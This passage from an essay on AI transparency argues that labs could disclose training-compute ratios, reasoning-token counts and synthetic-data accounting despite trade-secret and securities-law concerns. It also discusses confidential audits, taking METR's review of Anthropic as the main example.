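Trade secrecy is a serious objection to disclosure. Hindustan Times reports that leading laboratories usually guard their pre-training metrics closely, and Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's metrics gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A competitor who learned that a large gain came from reinforcement learning would know where to invest.

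Developers reveal less by disclosing ratios than absolute amounts, and ratios are often enough to attribute gains. A developer could say that RL compute grew by a factor of between three and ten since the last generation without giving the size of either run. xAI did something similar in its chart for Grok 4. OpenAI has also published percentage changes in its GPU use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the allocation to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline.

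Ratios can reveal more than the developer intends, though. If a is the share of GPUs that Astra-class models had before the cut, and the two groups cover the whole allocation, "most of the decline" means

0.5 × 0.59a < 0.17(1 − a) < 0.59a,

which puts a between 22% and 37%. A company that wants to keep its absolute figures private has to check what its ratios imply together, and may prefer wide ranges.

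Another reason to hide a model's reasoning is that competitors can train on it. DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen show how well this works, so developers are right to worry. But the risk comes from the text of the reasoning. Developers could still publish the number of tokens and the result for each task without giving competitors any worked solutions.

Securities law may also make disclosure harder. Anthropic has recently gone public, and thezvi notes that its quiet period, when a company limits what it says to investors, lasts until 14 December. After that, someone could still ask why a newly published figure was missing from the prospectus, or challenge the choices behind it. thezvi finds the difficulty plausible, but it is mainly a reason to delay. Microsoft, also a listed company, published its figure within days of OpenAI's.

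Synthetic data makes it unclear how to divide compute between training stages, even for a developer that wants to disclose the split. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units, reinforcement learning takes 20, and an older reasoning model uses 10 more to write examples for mid-training. Reasoning training makes up 15% of the total if those 10 units count towards the base model and 23% if they count towards reasoning. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in total training compute but don't assign it to a stage. Reporting it on a separate line, with the name of the model that wrote the data, would let readers calculate the share either way. The compute that trained the older model should stay out of the total, or each generation's total would include the compute used for all the previous ones.

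### What a confidential audit can settle

If even ranges would reveal too much, an auditor could see the exact figures and publish a conclusion. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest precedent. A German republication, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what METR's staff saw between August and October 2026, including metrics for pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, and benchmark results for internal models. These cover several of the disclosures above.

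Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Much of the most informative evidence was redacted, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A dispute about the study's main finding shows why that matters. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of AI in research. In a comment written after METR's report, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) suggests a different possible cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

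METR saw the data on reinforcement learning (RL) and may have good reasons to reject this explanation, but readers can't check those reasons. Anthropic could make a good test possible by publishing each generation's RL compute as a multiple of the previous generation's. A sharp rise in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation, while steady growth would count against it.

In a better audit, the developer and the auditor would agree in advance to publish whether the base model changed, a range for how much compute grew in each stage, and the ablation score. The auditor would confirm these results from internal records, and the developer could redact the methods but not the results.
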